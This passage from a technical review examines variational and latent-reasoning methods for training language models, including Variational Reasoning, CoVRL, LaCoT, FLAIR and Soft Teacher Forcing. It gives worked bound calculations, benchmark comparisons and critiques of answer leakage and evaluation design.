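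The sampler in this experiment saw only the question, and the answer affected training only through the reward. In a story task, Hu and colleagues did show the sampler the ending, and it had to write the fourth sentence of a five-sentence story from the other four. GPT-4 rated its sentences 3.4 on average, compared with 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning. The ending in this task is available in use as well as in training, so what the sampler learns doesn't have to carry over to a model that can't see the ending.

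### The Variational Reasoning pipeline

Zhou and colleagues put the answer directly into the prompt of a trained posterior. Their main experiment has four steps:

1. They fine-tune a base model on worked traces to obtain an initial reasoning model, which supplies the prior.
2. They fine-tune a separate copy of the base model as the posterior $q$. Its prompt contains the question and an answer hint.
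3. The posterior writes eight traces for each training question, and the program computes a weight for each.
4. They train the final model on the highest-weighted trace for each question, mixed with the original worked traces.

The weight estimates how much a trace should count under the true posterior:

$$w(z)=\left(\frac{p(z\mid x)}{q(z\mid x,y)}\right)^{1/|z|}\times\ \text{accuracy after } z$$

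Here $|z|$ is the number of tokens in the trace. The ratio favours traces that the initial model could plausibly have written without the hint. Accuracy is the share of correct answers among the eight that the initial model writes after the trace.

The exponent $1/|z|$ gives the per-token geometric mean described earlier, which keeps long traces from producing extreme weights, but it also biases the weights by removing most of the penalty for a single step that depends on the hint. Suppose a 2,000-token trace for factoring 8,051 is exactly as probable under the initial model as under the posterior, except where it decides to divide by 83, a choice the initial model would make one time in a thousand. The exact ratio is 0.001, but the geometric mean is $0.001^{1/2000}=0.997$. If all eight answers sampled after this trace are correct, its weight is 0.997. A trace that finds the factor by searching,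 without the hint, and has a ratio of 1 gets a weight of 0.75 if six of its eight answers are correct. The exact weights would favour the search 750 to 1, while the approximate weights favour the trace with the unexplained leap.

Zhou and colleagues considered two ways to estimate the accuracy factor. The program can score known correct answers by teacher forcing, or the model can write its own answers for a program to check. With only one correct wording, scoring is exact, as in VeriFree. With many wordings, scoring one at random may miss the one the model prefers. Zhou and colleagues show that for $m$ correct wordings and a total probability $P$ of answering correctly, the worst-case variances of a single estimate are

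$$(m-1)P^2\ \text{ for scoring},\qquad P(1-P)\ \text{ for checking}$$

With ten wordings and $P=0.5$, these are 2.25 and 0.25. Checking has the lower worst case whenever $P$ is at least $1/m$.

They compared the options on 1,000 training questions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The mathematics average was 45.41 with checked answers, 43.01 with the plain probability of the reference answer, and 45.38 with the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which needs no checker. The method can therefore score almost as well without a checker, although the best results in mathematics generally used one.

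### Training the posterior without teaching it to leak

The ELBO trains $q$ by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(z\mid x,y))$, an average over traces that $q$ itself writes. In pilot experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that this did not behave as they had hoped. They describe a posterior that struggles to use the hint without falling into shortcuts, such as copying answer tokens into the trace. They switched to the opposite direction, called the forward KL divergence:

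$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,q(z\mid x,y)\big)$$

This averages over the true posterior, which is approximated by sampling traces from the prior and weighting each by its accuracy. In practice, this is supervised fine-tuning of $q$ on the weighted traces. In the two-trace example, $q$ learns to write the two traces equally often.

Both directions have the same optimum, since either divergence is zero when $q$ equals the true posterior, but $q$ learns from different traces on the way there. In the forward direction, the traces come from a model that has not seen the hint. That model can guess an answer but cannot copy one, so $q$ gets few examples of leakage to imitate. The search problem returns, however, because a question that the prior never solves provides no successful trace for training $q$. The hope is that $q$ learns to use hints on solvable questions and applies the skill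 to harder ones.

Zhou and colleagues do not report how often each version leaks, but they include a baseline that allows an indirect comparison. Cetin and colleagues' reinforcement learning teachers (RLT) learn to explain a known solution to a student model, with a reward that closely resembles the ordinary ELBO. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the full training set, RLT averaged 47.57 in mathematics, and the four versions of Variational Reasoning ranged from 47.92 to 48.99. At 32 billion parameters, the best version scored 72.01 and RLT scored 70.43. These differences are small and reflect other changes besides the direction of the KL divergence.

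### How much the hint contributed

The main results for Qwen3-4B are below. The mathematics column averages five benchmarks, and the other column averages tests of programming, science and general knowledge.

| Model | Mathematics | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.38 | 18.26 |
| Fine-tuned on worked traces (baseline) | 51.35 | 40.40 |
| Variational Reasoning, no checker in the weights | 55.23 | 45.60 |
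| Variational Reasoning, checked answers | 55.72 | 46.12 |
| Checked answers, but no hint | 48.18 | 37.80 |

This experiment also used annotated reasoning. The initial model learned from 16,710 long traces written by two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, and the final training set included those traces again. Fine-tuning on the traces alone accounts for 30 points of the 34-point gain in mathematics over the base model.

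The hint could also contain much more than the final answer. In the example Zhou and colleagues publish, the question is which of five shapes is the same as an equiangular parallelogram. The hint defines all the shapes, rules out the wrong options and concludes that the answer is a rectangle. The posterior then expands this short derivation into a much longer trace with repeated checks, which is easier than finding a derivation from the letter A alone.

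When the initial model wrote the extra traces from the question alone, without the hint, the result was 3.2 points worse than the baseline. Adding these unaided traces to the worked ones apparently did harm. Using hinted traces instead raised the result by 7.5 points, so they must have contained something that the final model could use on new questions without a hint.

A smaller experiment left the original traces out of the final training set. Using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Zhou and colleagues trained the posterior on 15,710 examples and had it write eight traces for each of 1,000 different questions. Training on all these traces, in proportion to their weights, gave a mathematics average of 45.65, compared with 40.41 for fine-tuning on the worked traces for 1,000 questions. The posterior can therefore handle questions outside its training data, but the comparison is somewhat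 uneven because the posterior was trained on far more annotations than the baseline. Fine-tuning on all the worked traces gave 45.91, almost the same as training on the posterior's traces for 1,000 questions.

They also ran the pipeline only once. A full version would alternate between improving the posterior and improving the model, as the theory suggests.

### Coupling the prior and the posterior

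Wen and colleagues propose CoVRL, which trains a single model with two prompts. With one prompt, the model reasons and then answers. With the other, it is given the answer first and then writes the reasoning. Training starts directly from a base model and uses only reference answers as targets, so it needs no worked traces.

Wen and colleagues argue that sampling from the posterior alone leaves a gap between training and use. The KL term in the ELBO discourages the posterior from writing traces that the prior would rarely write. It does not make the posterior cover everything the prior would write, so some of the model's habitual ways of reasoning may get no training at all. The model then relies on those habits when no answer is available. To prevent this, CoVRL replaces $q$ in the ELBO with an equal mixture of the two distributions at every token:

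$$p'(z_t\mid z_{<t},x,y)=\tfrac12\,p(z_t\mid z_{<t},x)+\tfrac12\,q(z_t\mid z_{<t},x,y)$$

Sampling from this mixture would mean running both prompts for every new token, so the program picks one of the two prompts at random for each training example, samples the whole trace with it, and corrects for the difference with importance ratios. The reward is the log-probability of the reference answer, as in single-sample JEPO. A separate loss keeps the mixture close to the prior, and another trains the model to give the reference answer after traces that score above average.

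The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and general questions from the web, with all mathematics removed. Wen and colleagues retrained the competing methods with the same settings, including Lin and colleagues' RAVR, which samples its traces from the posterior. The averages cover nine benchmarks.

| Method | Source of traces | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 37.8 |
| LaTRO | prior | 44.7 |
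| Single-sample JEPO | prior | 46.5 |
| VeriFree | prior | 47.1 |
| RAVR | posterior | 47.8 |
| RLPR | prior | 47.9 |
| CoVRL | both | 50.2 |

RAVR did about as well as the best method that samples from the prior, so seeing the answer was not enough to give an advantage. CoVRL gained a further 2.3 points. Its improvement also carried over to mathematics, where accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 44.7% to 66.3%. Each training step took 36 seconds, moderately longer than the 30 seconds for GRPO.

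The proportions of prior and posterior traces affected both trace length and accuracy. When nine traces in ten came from the prior, the traces became shorter during training, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the model reducing its KL loss because the reward was hard to improve. When nine in ten came from the posterior, the traces grew longer and accuracy was higher than with the mostly prior mixture, but lower than with an even split.

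The weight on the KL term mattered even more. Cutting it to a tenth reduced the average to 27.4%, about ten points below the untrained model. The prior and posterior diverged, and training became unstable. Switching the reward from log-probabilities to probabilities, or from sums to averages over tokens, changed the result by less than a point. Much of the method's success therefore seems to depend on keeping the hinted traces close to what the model can write without a hint.

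CoVRL helped less when the model could already reason well. On versions of Qwen3 previously trained to reason, it raised the average score from 55.9% to 59.9% at 8 billion parameters and from 61.6% to 62.5% at 14 billion, but scores on several benchmarks fell.

### Inferring the thoughts behind ordinary text

Ruan and colleagues treat a passage of text as the answer. They use a posterior conditioned on the passage to infer thoughts that could have led to it, such as an explanation the passage omits of why principal component analysis subtracts the mean. They then train a model on the passage together with the inferred thoughts.

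In the first experiments, a stronger model supplied the thoughts. Training on text enriched with them gave 25.4% accuracy on MATH, compared with 5.7% for training on the same amount of raw text. The model learned much more from limited data, but the thoughts were effectively reasoning annotations, because they passed on some of the stronger model's knowledge.

Another experiment removed the strong teacher. A model with about a billion parameters inferred thoughts for its own training text, trained on the result, and then inferred better thoughts. It kept improving for at least three rounds and did better than models trained on raw text. Drawing more candidate thoughts increased the gain, as expected from a tighter multi-sample bound. The inferred thoughts only have to make a web page easier to predict, whether or not they match what its author had in mind.

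### Posterior sampling for visual reasoning

*Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (Sun, Hua and colleagues, 2025) extends the GFlowNet approach to questions about images, where traces can run to about a thousand tokens. Computing a reward at every token would take a lot of compute, so the paper's method, LaCoT, computes it at every eighth token and interpolates linearly between those values. As in Hu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the sampler is given the question (and here the image) but not the answer, which is used to compute the reward.

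The design relies on annotations throughout. The starting models learned from existing collections of visual reasoning traces. GFlowNet training uses 3,000 examples. During this training, the program compares each new trace with a reference trace written by a model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, and discards new traces that score too low. Without this filter, the sampler drifted towards high-likelihood but meaningless text.

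At inference, LaCoT samples several traces and answers and chooses the answer with the highest estimated marginal likelihood, a procedure Sun and colleagues call BiN. The table shows accuracy for models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Model and selection method | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 38.2 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuned on traces | 62.7 | 38.7 | 50.6 |
| Fine-tuned on traces, with BiN | 64.4 | 38.9 | 51.6 |
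| LaCoT, highest-scoring single answer | 62.2 | 26.5 | 47.3 |
| LaCoT, with BiN | 68.4 | 43.3 | 54.9 |

Comparing LaCoT with the original model mixes the effect of training with the effect of sampling several answers. When both use BiN, LaCoT beats ordinary fine-tuning by 3.3 to 4.4 points. The MathVerse gain is uncertain, because Sun and colleagues report 39.7 for the same model in their comparison of selection methods, which would reduce the gain to 0.8 points. When the program picked the answer with the highest likelihood, LaCoT did worse than the original model on all three benchmarks. The training appears to produce varied traces that are useful together, but a trace's likelihood is a poor guide to whether it is right.

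### Derivation or rationalisation

An exact sampler for the true posterior would largely avoid the problem. By Bayes' rule, a trace with zero probability under the prior also has zero probability under the posterior. Conditioning on the answer therefore changes only how often each trace appears, and any rationalisation in the sample is one the model could have generated without the answer. TRICE has this property once a successful trace generated without the hint replaces the hinted one. A trained posterior like Zhou and colleagues' or CoVRL's can generate traces that are very unlikely under the prior, and the KL term is the main defence against them.

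The KL term does little to discourage leakage when the answer is easy to guess. If $q$ always writes a trace that only states the answer, the reconstruction term is close to zero and the ELBO is roughly $\log p(z\mid x)$, the log-probability that the model would state that answer from the question alone. For a long proof, this might be hundreds below zero, so copying scores very badly. For the factors of 8,051, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing them, it is −6.9. But on a multiple-choice question with five options, a model that has learned to guess at random scores $\log 0.2=-1.609$. That is higher than −1.715, the best bound available to the two-trace model, which sometimes reasons carefully.

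In a long trace, the penalty for one unexplained leap can also be small compared with the penalty for differences of style. The leap to 83 adds 6.9 whether the trace has 20 tokens or 2,000. If the posterior's wording makes every token 1% less probable under the prior, a 2,000-token trace incurs a further penalty of about 20. Imitating the prior's phrasing can then reduce the total more than removing the leap would. CoVRL's mixture also reduces the penalty for the leap. If the leap has probability 1 under the posterior and 0.001 under the prior, the mixture's KL divergence at that token is about 2.8 instead of 6.9.

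The KL term also pulls the prior towards the posterior, which can do harm when the posterior has used the hint badly. A model trained on traces that start by dividing by the right factor learns to start with a division too. On a new number it has no hint, so it will divide by something that only looks suitable and continue as if the choice had been justified. A strong KL penalty on the posterior reduces the number of such traces, but the model still learns from the ones that remain.

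The KL term also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is valid. A trace that dismisses four options in a sentence each and settles on the fifth is ordinary text, and a language model could write an equally fluent version for any of the five. Such a trace has a small KL penalty even if the hint alone determined the choice. One direct test would be to give the posterior a wrong answer as its hint. If it argued for the wrong answer just as fluently, there would be little reason to trust its traces for correct answers as derivations.

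Some traces that began from the answer are still worth keeping. Mathematicians often find valid proofs by working backwards. For training, it matters whether each step follows and whether a model could find the steps from the question. Zhou and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both found higher scores on new questions, which suggests that many hinted traces meet the second requirement well enough to be useful.

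There is less evidence on whether the steps follow logically. Wen and colleagues asked three language models to rate traces from before and after CoVRL training on 100 MMLU-Pro questions. On a 1-to-5 scale, the ratings for logical validity rose by 0.10 to 0.19, to about 3 at most, while accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 36.7% to 46.5%. With ratings this low, many answers could still be right for reasons the trace does not give.

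## Teacher forcing for continuous states: the FLAIR spoken-dialogue experiment

Continuous states are slow to train because the model must compute them one after another. Generating $n$ states takes $n+1$ sequential passes through the model, according to *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026). Backpropagation also requires keeping every intermediate result in memory. According to *Mull-Tokens* (2025), errors accumulate when the chain is long.

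Teacher forcing would avoid the sequential passes, but it needs the states in advance. *Mull-Tokens* inserts a fixed number of placeholder tokens and computes their states together, without feedback from one state to the next. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* keeps the feedback but needs written annotations to supply the states. FLAIR, Wu and colleagues' spoken-dialogue model, gets its states from a helper network instead.

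### States in place of silence

FLAIR is a full-duplex model, so it can listen and speak at the same time. It works in 80-millisecond frames. In each frame it receives the sum of a vector for the incoming sound and a vector for its own previous output, then predicts its next output. Earlier full-duplex models typically output the same silence token in every frame while the user talks. FLAIR uses these frames for hidden reasoning, and a ten-second question gives it 125 of them. This adds no passes, because the model has to run in every frame anyway.

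In each frame the model assigns a probability $w_t(v)$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary. FLAIR doesn't pick a token. It uses the probabilities as weights in an average:

$$z_t=\sum_v w_t(v)\,e_v$$

Here $e_v$ is the embedding of $v$, the vector that normally represents that token as an input. With weights of 0.7 on "river" and 0.3 on "bank", the state lies on the line between the two embeddings, closer to "river". The next frame receives this state in place of the silence token.

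The helper, which Wu and colleagues call the Global-aware Expert, is a BERT-style encoder, so its output at each frame can depend on the whole dialogue, including the reply. For each frame of the user's turn, it outputs its own vocabulary weights, which the program turns into a state using the same formula. The main model can then process the whole dialogue in one parallel pass.

| | While the user speaks | During the reply |
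|---|---|---|
| Input in training | Speech and the helper's state | Speech and the previous token of the reference reply |
| Training target | The helper's weights for the next frame | The next token of the reference reply |
| Input in use | Speech and the model's own state | Speech and the model's own previous token |

The published equations give the input state and the target weights the same frame number. Taken literally, the equations would let the model copy its target from its input. A diagram in Wu and colleagues' conference slides shows the intended arrangement, in which the model receives state 1 and learns to predict state 2.

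### Losses and training stages

The complete training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{reply}}+3\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}+5\,\mathcal L_{\text{timing}}$$

The reply loss is the negative log-probability of the reference reply, computed by teacher forcing. The token that starts the reply counts 20 times and the token that ends it counts 10 times, to emphasise when the model must start or stop speaking.

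The KL loss covers the frames in which the model listens. Writing $w^{\text{helper}}_t$ for the helper's weights and $w_t$ for the model's, it is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{listening}}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}[w^{\text{helper}}_t]\,\|\,w_t\big)$$

The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which treats the helper's weights as constants when computing this term's gradient. The KL loss therefore updates only the model, moving it towards the helper.

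The timing loss trains a small extra network to predict, frame by frame, whether the model should be reasoning or speaking. During training, the data specify this. In use, the network's predictions control when the model switches between continuous states and words, including when it switches back to listening because the user interrupts.

Fine-tuning for hidden reasoning has two stages. The first uses only the reply loss, whose gradients pass through the states into the helper, so the helper learns to produce states that make the reply more probable. The second uses all three losses and trains the helper and the main model together. Wu and colleagues chose the weights of 3 and 5 by trying many combinations. After training they discard the helper.

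### How far this is an evidence lower bound

Wu and colleagues derive the conditional ELBO correctly. They describe their loss as "inspired by" this bound, which is fair because the loss departs from it in several ways.

The deployed model has no randomness in its states, so one can calculate the reply's probability exactly by running the model through the recording frame by frame and then scoring the reply. Wu and colleagues introduce the bound because the integral over hidden states is generally intractable, but here there is nothing to average over. The difficulty is that the exact calculation takes 125 sequential steps for a ten-second question. The helper allows parallel training, which is valuable but isn't the normal purpose of a variational bound.

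The helper's states are deterministic too, so each state's distribution puts all its probability on a single vector. For continuous vectors, the KL divergence between two such distributions is infinite unless the vectors are identical. FLAIR's KL term is finite because it compares vocabulary weights instead. This would be correct if each state were a single token sampled according to those weights. The reconstruction term should then average the log-probability of the reply over the sampled tokens, but FLAIR feeds in one blended vector.

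This difference can break the inequality. Suppose there is a single state, and both the helper and the model put half their weight on "Paris" and half on "Rome". The reply has probability 0.9 after "Paris" and 0.1 after "Rome". With a randomly drawn token, the marginal likelihood is 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.693, and the ELBO is −1.204. After the blend of the two vectors, a neural network could give the reply any probability. If that probability is 0.6, FLAIR's objective is −0.511, which is above the log-likelihood it is supposed to bound.

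The stop-gradient keeps the KL penalty from affecting FLAIR's helper, so the helper is trained on the reconstruction term alone. In the two-trace example, this training would favour the helper that always proposed trace B, which had the best reconstruction term but the worst bound.

Keeping the KL penalty from reaching the helper probably has a benefit too. In Altabaa and Lafferty's analysis, a KL weight above 1 penalises informative hidden variables, and FLAIR's weight is 3. Because the helper never receives this penalty, it isn't pushed to make its states uninformative, which is a common cause of posterior collapse. But this also means that nothing in the loss discourages answer leakage. If the reply is "Canberra", the helper can put nearly all its weight on "Canberra" in every listening frame.

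Reweighting is the least serious departure. Every weight in the loss is at least 1 and multiplies a non-negative quantity, so increasing a weight lowers the objective. A valid lower bound would therefore stay valid, though looser. The timing loss has no counterpart in the ELBO, but adding it also lowers the objective. These changes do make training prioritise starting and stopping at the right moment.

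With the helper's weights held fixed, the KL loss equals, up to a constant, the ordinary next-token loss with the helper's probabilities as the target instead of a single correct token. This is distillation, the training of one model on another's output probabilities. FLAIR is easier to understand as distillation from a helper that has already received the reply than as variational inference.

### What the model can learn from the helper

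The main model has received only part of the question, so it cannot reproduce everything the helper puts into the states. For a given history, the KL loss is lowest when the main model's weights equal the average of the helper's weights over all the dialogues that could follow.

Suppose the user has said "What is the capital of", ten replies are equally common in the training data, and the helper always puts its full weight on the coming reply. In the first frame, the model can do no better than put a tenth of its weight on each of the ten cities, at a loss of $\log 10=2.303$. From the next frame on, the model's input includes the helper's previous state, which already identifies the city, so the model can copy it at no loss. Over 25 frames, or two seconds, the average loss is only 0.092 per frame, and training appears to have gone very well.

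When the model is in use, no helper supplies the city. The model feeds back its own blend of ten cities, an input it never received in this training, and continues from there. This is the usual mismatch between training and use, but it is worse here because the helper's states can contain information about the future that no listener could have.

How much leakage matters depends on the frame. Once the user has said "Australia", putting weight on "Canberra" is sensible and might help the reply begin well, but it would be an early guess at the answer, without intermediate steps. The reply loss favours whatever state makes the reply most probable, and for short factual questions that is likely to be the answer itself. Wu and colleagues do not report which words receive the most weight.

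FLAIR's training has no stage in which the model practises on its own states. Other systems that do have one give some idea of how much this might reduce accuracy. *LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained an encoder to turn each sentence of a worked solution into a block of vectors, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to generate such blocks from a question. In the first stage of the model's training, the earlier blocks in its context always came from the encoder. In the second stage, the model generated all the blocks itself, and the answer loss could change them. After both stages, the model averaged 43.5% on seven mathematics benchmarks. Without the second stage, it averaged 27.9%, below the 41.3% for fine-tuning on the written solutions.

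Not all of that difference comes from the mismatch, since the second stage also adds training and gives the answer loss direct influence over the states. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect better in *LaST0.5*, which compares ways of training a robot controller that predicts three continuous states before it chooses its movements. With matched settings, the controller succeeded in 97.5% of simulated tasks when trained on the correct states (teacher forcing), 99.4% when trained on its own states generated one after another, and 99.6% when it generated them all at once. The failure rate was at least four times as high with teacher forcing, even though the chain had only three states. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the controller relying too heavily on states that were always perfect in training.

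FLAIR may be less vulnerable, because new speech arrives in every frame and can correct a state that has gone wrong. Wu and colleagues could measure the effect of the mismatch directly by scoring the reference replies once with the helper's states and once with the model's own, then comparing the scores. They don't report this comparison. Training on the model's own states would reduce the mismatch, but it would bring back the sequential computation that the helper avoids.

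### Soft Teacher Forcing

Fahes and colleagues respond to the same obstacle by keeping reasoning in text and using continuous vectors only as a training aid. Their method, published in October 2026, starts from a question with a worked solution. The model first processes the true sequence in one parallel pass and predicts every token from the true tokens before it. Each prediction becomes a weighted average of embeddings, as in FLAIR. The program then mixes this average with the embedding of the true token:

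$$\text{input}_i=(1-\alpha)\,e_{s_i}+\alpha\sum_v p(v\mid s_{<i})\,e_v$$

Here $s_i$ is the true token at position $i$. The program draws $\alpha$ at random from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1, so most inputs are close to either the true token or the model's prediction. The model trains on these inputs with the usual next-token loss. After training, it writes ordinary text.

Each prediction comes from the true history, so errors cannot build up from one position to the next. The method needs no helper or sequential passes, but it needs reasoning annotations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, averaged over five training runs. For the noise method, it uses the results from the best noise level on each benchmark.

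| Training method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher forcing | 44.7 | 14.4 |
| True tokens with random noise added | 45.6 | 14.4 |
| Scheduled sampling | 46.4 | 15.0 |
| Predictions only ($\alpha=1$) | 44.7 | 13.1 |
| Soft Teacher Forcing | 49.3 | 16.2 |

The gain over ordinary teacher forcing on GSM8K was 2.1 to 4.1 points across seven models, using predictions over the full vocabulary. The 49.3 in the table comes from a variant that keeps only the five most probable tokens. Each training step took 42% longer. When Fahes and colleagues computed each soft token from the ones before it, accuracy fell as the number of passes grew beyond a few.

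Fahes and colleagues also found that soft tokens made from the model's raw internal vectors, as in the continuous-reasoning method Coconut, did worse than averages of vocabulary embeddings, scoring 46.8% on GSM8K and showing no gain on MATH. They point out that a weighted average always stays within the region that the vocabulary's embeddings span, whereas a raw internal vector may be unlike any input from pretraining. This supports FLAIR's choice of state.

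The other result was that feeding soft tokens back at inference, as FLAIR does, lowered accuracy from 48.5% to 43.3%, even though the model had trained with them. But those soft tokens replaced written solution steps, which contain a lot of information. FLAIR's states replace a silence token that contains almost none, so much less information can be lost.

### Data and results

FLAIR starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text model with 7 billion parameters, and a speech encoder with 600 million. Most of its data is synthetic dialogue made from ordinary text. Sentences are assigned alternately to the user and the assistant, and speech synthesisers read them out, which produces 530,000 hours of audio. Another 70,000 hours are synthetic conversations of an assistant answering questions. The remaining 20,000 hours use real recordings, with questions that a language model wrote about the transcripts.

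None of this data contains reasoning annotations, so it counts as outcome data. However, larger models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-120b, wrote many of the replies, so both the helper and the main model learn partly from the answers of stronger models, though not from their reasoning.

The table compares FLAIR with and without hidden reasoning. The first six rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last two give a GPT model's ratings from 1 to 5. The first column of scores is for the model before fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues tested on four of the benchmarks.

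| Benchmark | Pre-training only | Without hidden reasoning | With hidden reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Questions | 63.6 | 73.0 | 78.0 | +5.0 |
| WebQuestions | 40.4 | 41.7 | 43.0 | +1.3 |
| TriviaQA | – | 53.8 | 51.2 | −2.6 |
| SDQA | – | 54.4 | 56.2 | +1.8 |
| OpenbookQA | 61.3 | 72.9 | 74.2 | +1.3 |
| MMSU | 49.5 | 50.2 | 56.2 | +6.0 |
| AlpacaEval | – | 3.80 | 3.85 | +0.05 |
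| CommonEval | – | 3.54 | 3.65 | +0.11 |

The average gain on the six accuracy tests is 2.1 points, most of it from MMSU and Llama Questions. MMSU is a multiple-choice test of speech understanding and reasoning, so one would hope for a large gain there. Wu and colleagues say the gain on WebQuestions is small because recalling facts requires little reasoning. This explanation doesn't fit the other results very well. Llama Questions also tests factual knowledge but has the second-largest gain, while the score on TriviaQA, another factual test, fell.

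The results have no error bars. On a test with 300 questions, a rise from 73% to 78% is 15 more correct answers, and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores would be about 3.5 points. That gain could easily be partly luck, and the changes of one or two points are even weaker evidence.

FLAIR's lead over other full-duplex models is much larger than the effect of hidden reasoning. The best of these models scored 30.0% on MMSU, while FLAIR scored 50.2% even without hidden reasoning. Most of the lead must therefore come from FLAIR's base model, data and architecture.

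Hidden reasoning left conversational behaviour mostly unchanged. The model yielded to every interruption on one test with or without it, and on a second test its replies after interruptions scored slightly higher with it (4.22 against 4.08 out of 5). With hidden reasoning, the model took 0.06 seconds longer to start its reply on both tests of turn-taking (0.39 against 0.33 seconds on one and 0.43 against 0.37 on the other), a delay that a user would hardly notice. The method adds no computation per frame, but these delays contradict Wu and colleagues' statement that it adds no latency.

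### Did both versions have equal training?

Wu and colleagues do not say how they trained the version without hidden reasoning. It must have had some fine-tuning, since it scores 9.4 points higher on Llama Questions than the pre-trained model. It could be a separate model fine-tuned on the same data with silence tokens, or FLAIR itself with silence tokens put back in place of the states. The second option would put the version without hidden reasoning at a disadvantage, because FLAIR's fine-tuning replaces those tokens with states.

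The amount of fine-tuning data is also uncertain. The paper describes fine-tuning for hidden reasoning on all the data, which would be 620,000 hours. The slides by Wu and colleagues assign the 530,000 hours of synthetic dialogue to pre-training and list only the other 90,000 for fine-tuning. If one version was fine-tuned on 620,000 hours and the other on 90,000, the comparison would partly measure the difference in data.

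Training length alone can produce or remove gains of this size. Fahes and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with ordinary and with soft teacher forcing. On GSM8K, soft teacher forcing was 0.5 points worse after 5,000 steps, 3.8 points better after 10,000 and 0.9 points better after 15,000. They report a gain of 2.6 points, the difference between the two methods' best results. FLAIR's average gain is smaller than that, and there is no comparable check of whether it depends on training length.

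Even with identical data and training time, the comparison would not show why hidden reasoning helps. The KL loss gives FLAIR a detailed target in every listening frame, based on a helper that has received the reply, whereas a conventional model learns only to predict silence in those frames. Learning to anticipate the reply might improve the model's internal processing of speech even if the states it feeds back have no effect. A third model could test this if it were trained to predict the helper's weights but always received the silence token as input. If it matched FLAIR, the benefit would come from the training target and not from the chain of states.

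### The plot of 300 questions

The only direct evidence about the states is a single plot. Wu and colleagues took 300 items from Llama Questions and collected the vectors for the user's speech, the target text and the states that the model produced while listening. They plotted these vectors with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close together. The states lie between the speech and the text. Wu and colleagues describe them as a bridge, and say that in one part of the plot they take the shortest path to the target. In their slides, they more cautiously call the plot qualitative evidence that the states contain information related to the response.

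A t-SNE plot is not enough evidence for the stronger description. t-SNE is designed to preserve which points are close neighbours, but it distorts larger distances to fit everything on the page. A straight line in the plot may be a winding route in the original space, and a region that looks empty may not be empty there. The layout can also change with the method's settings and random starting point.

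The states may also lie near the target text simply because both are made from vocabulary embeddings. Each state is a weighted average of these embeddings, so it would fall in the same region of the space as the text even if the weights had nothing to do with the question. The plot also pools all 300 items. To show that the states anticipate a reply, it would have to show that each question's states are closer to its own answer than to the other 299 answers.

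That comparison can be made without a plot, because FLAIR's states are unusually easy to inspect. The model computes each state from a list of weighted words, so a researcher could print the top few words for each frame alongside what the user had said so far. Those words might include the answer, intermediate steps towards it, or words with no obvious connection to it. None of these results would show that the reply depends on the states. To test that, a researcher would have to intervene, for example by replacing the states for one question with those from another and checking whether the reply changes.

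## Other models that learn continuous states through a lower bound

FLAIR's states are deterministic, so its lower bound has nothing to average over. Several other models sample each state from a Gaussian distribution, so their bounds average over states in the usual way and gradients can pass through the samples.

### Latent Thought Models

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation*, train a language model in which the outcome is a whole text, with no separate question. A set of vectors $z$, which they call latent thought vectors, guides a Transformer decoder as it writes the text. The prior is a standard normal distribution, the same for every text. Each text $y$ has its own Gaussian posterior, with a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each coordinate, so the bound is

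$$\log p(y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y\mid z)\big]-\frac12\sum_i\big(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\log\sigma_i^2\big)$$

The sum is the KL term written out. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 2.3 nats (units of natural logarithm) to it, so using that coordinate raises the lower bound only if it increases the text's log-probability by more than 2.3 nats.

Most variational models use an encoder to output the posterior's means and standard deviations in one pass, but Latent Thought Models have no encoder. For each training text, the program holds the decoder fixed and takes several steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, adjusting the means and standard deviations to raise the bound. It then updates the decoder using vectors drawn from the fitted posterior. This is close to He and colleagues' remedy for posterior collapse. The procedure takes a lot of compute because each step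 of fitting the posterior needs a forward and a backward pass through the decoder.

The same procedure has to run when the model is in use, because the prior is identical for all texts and a prompt can influence $z$ only if the program fits $z$ to it. This gives the model another way to use computation, and Kong and colleagues find that more inner steps can compensate for a smaller model.

Latent Thought Models have lower reported perplexity than ordinary autoregressive models and discrete diffusion models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better. Before scoring a text, the program fits $z$ to that same text, and the KL term adds a penalty for the information $z$ carries about it. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, its reconstruction term is 2,800 nats and its KL term is 200 nats. The total is 3 nats per token, so the perplexity is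 at most $e^3 \approx 20.1$. Leaving out the KL term would give 16.4, which is unfairly low because it ignores the information in $z$. The reported perplexities are upper bounds that include the KL term, so they allow a fair comparison of likelihoods, although the model reaches its score only after processing the complete text.

The GSM8K results use pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt would score 41%, so these results can't be compared with the single-attempt accuracies in earlier sections.

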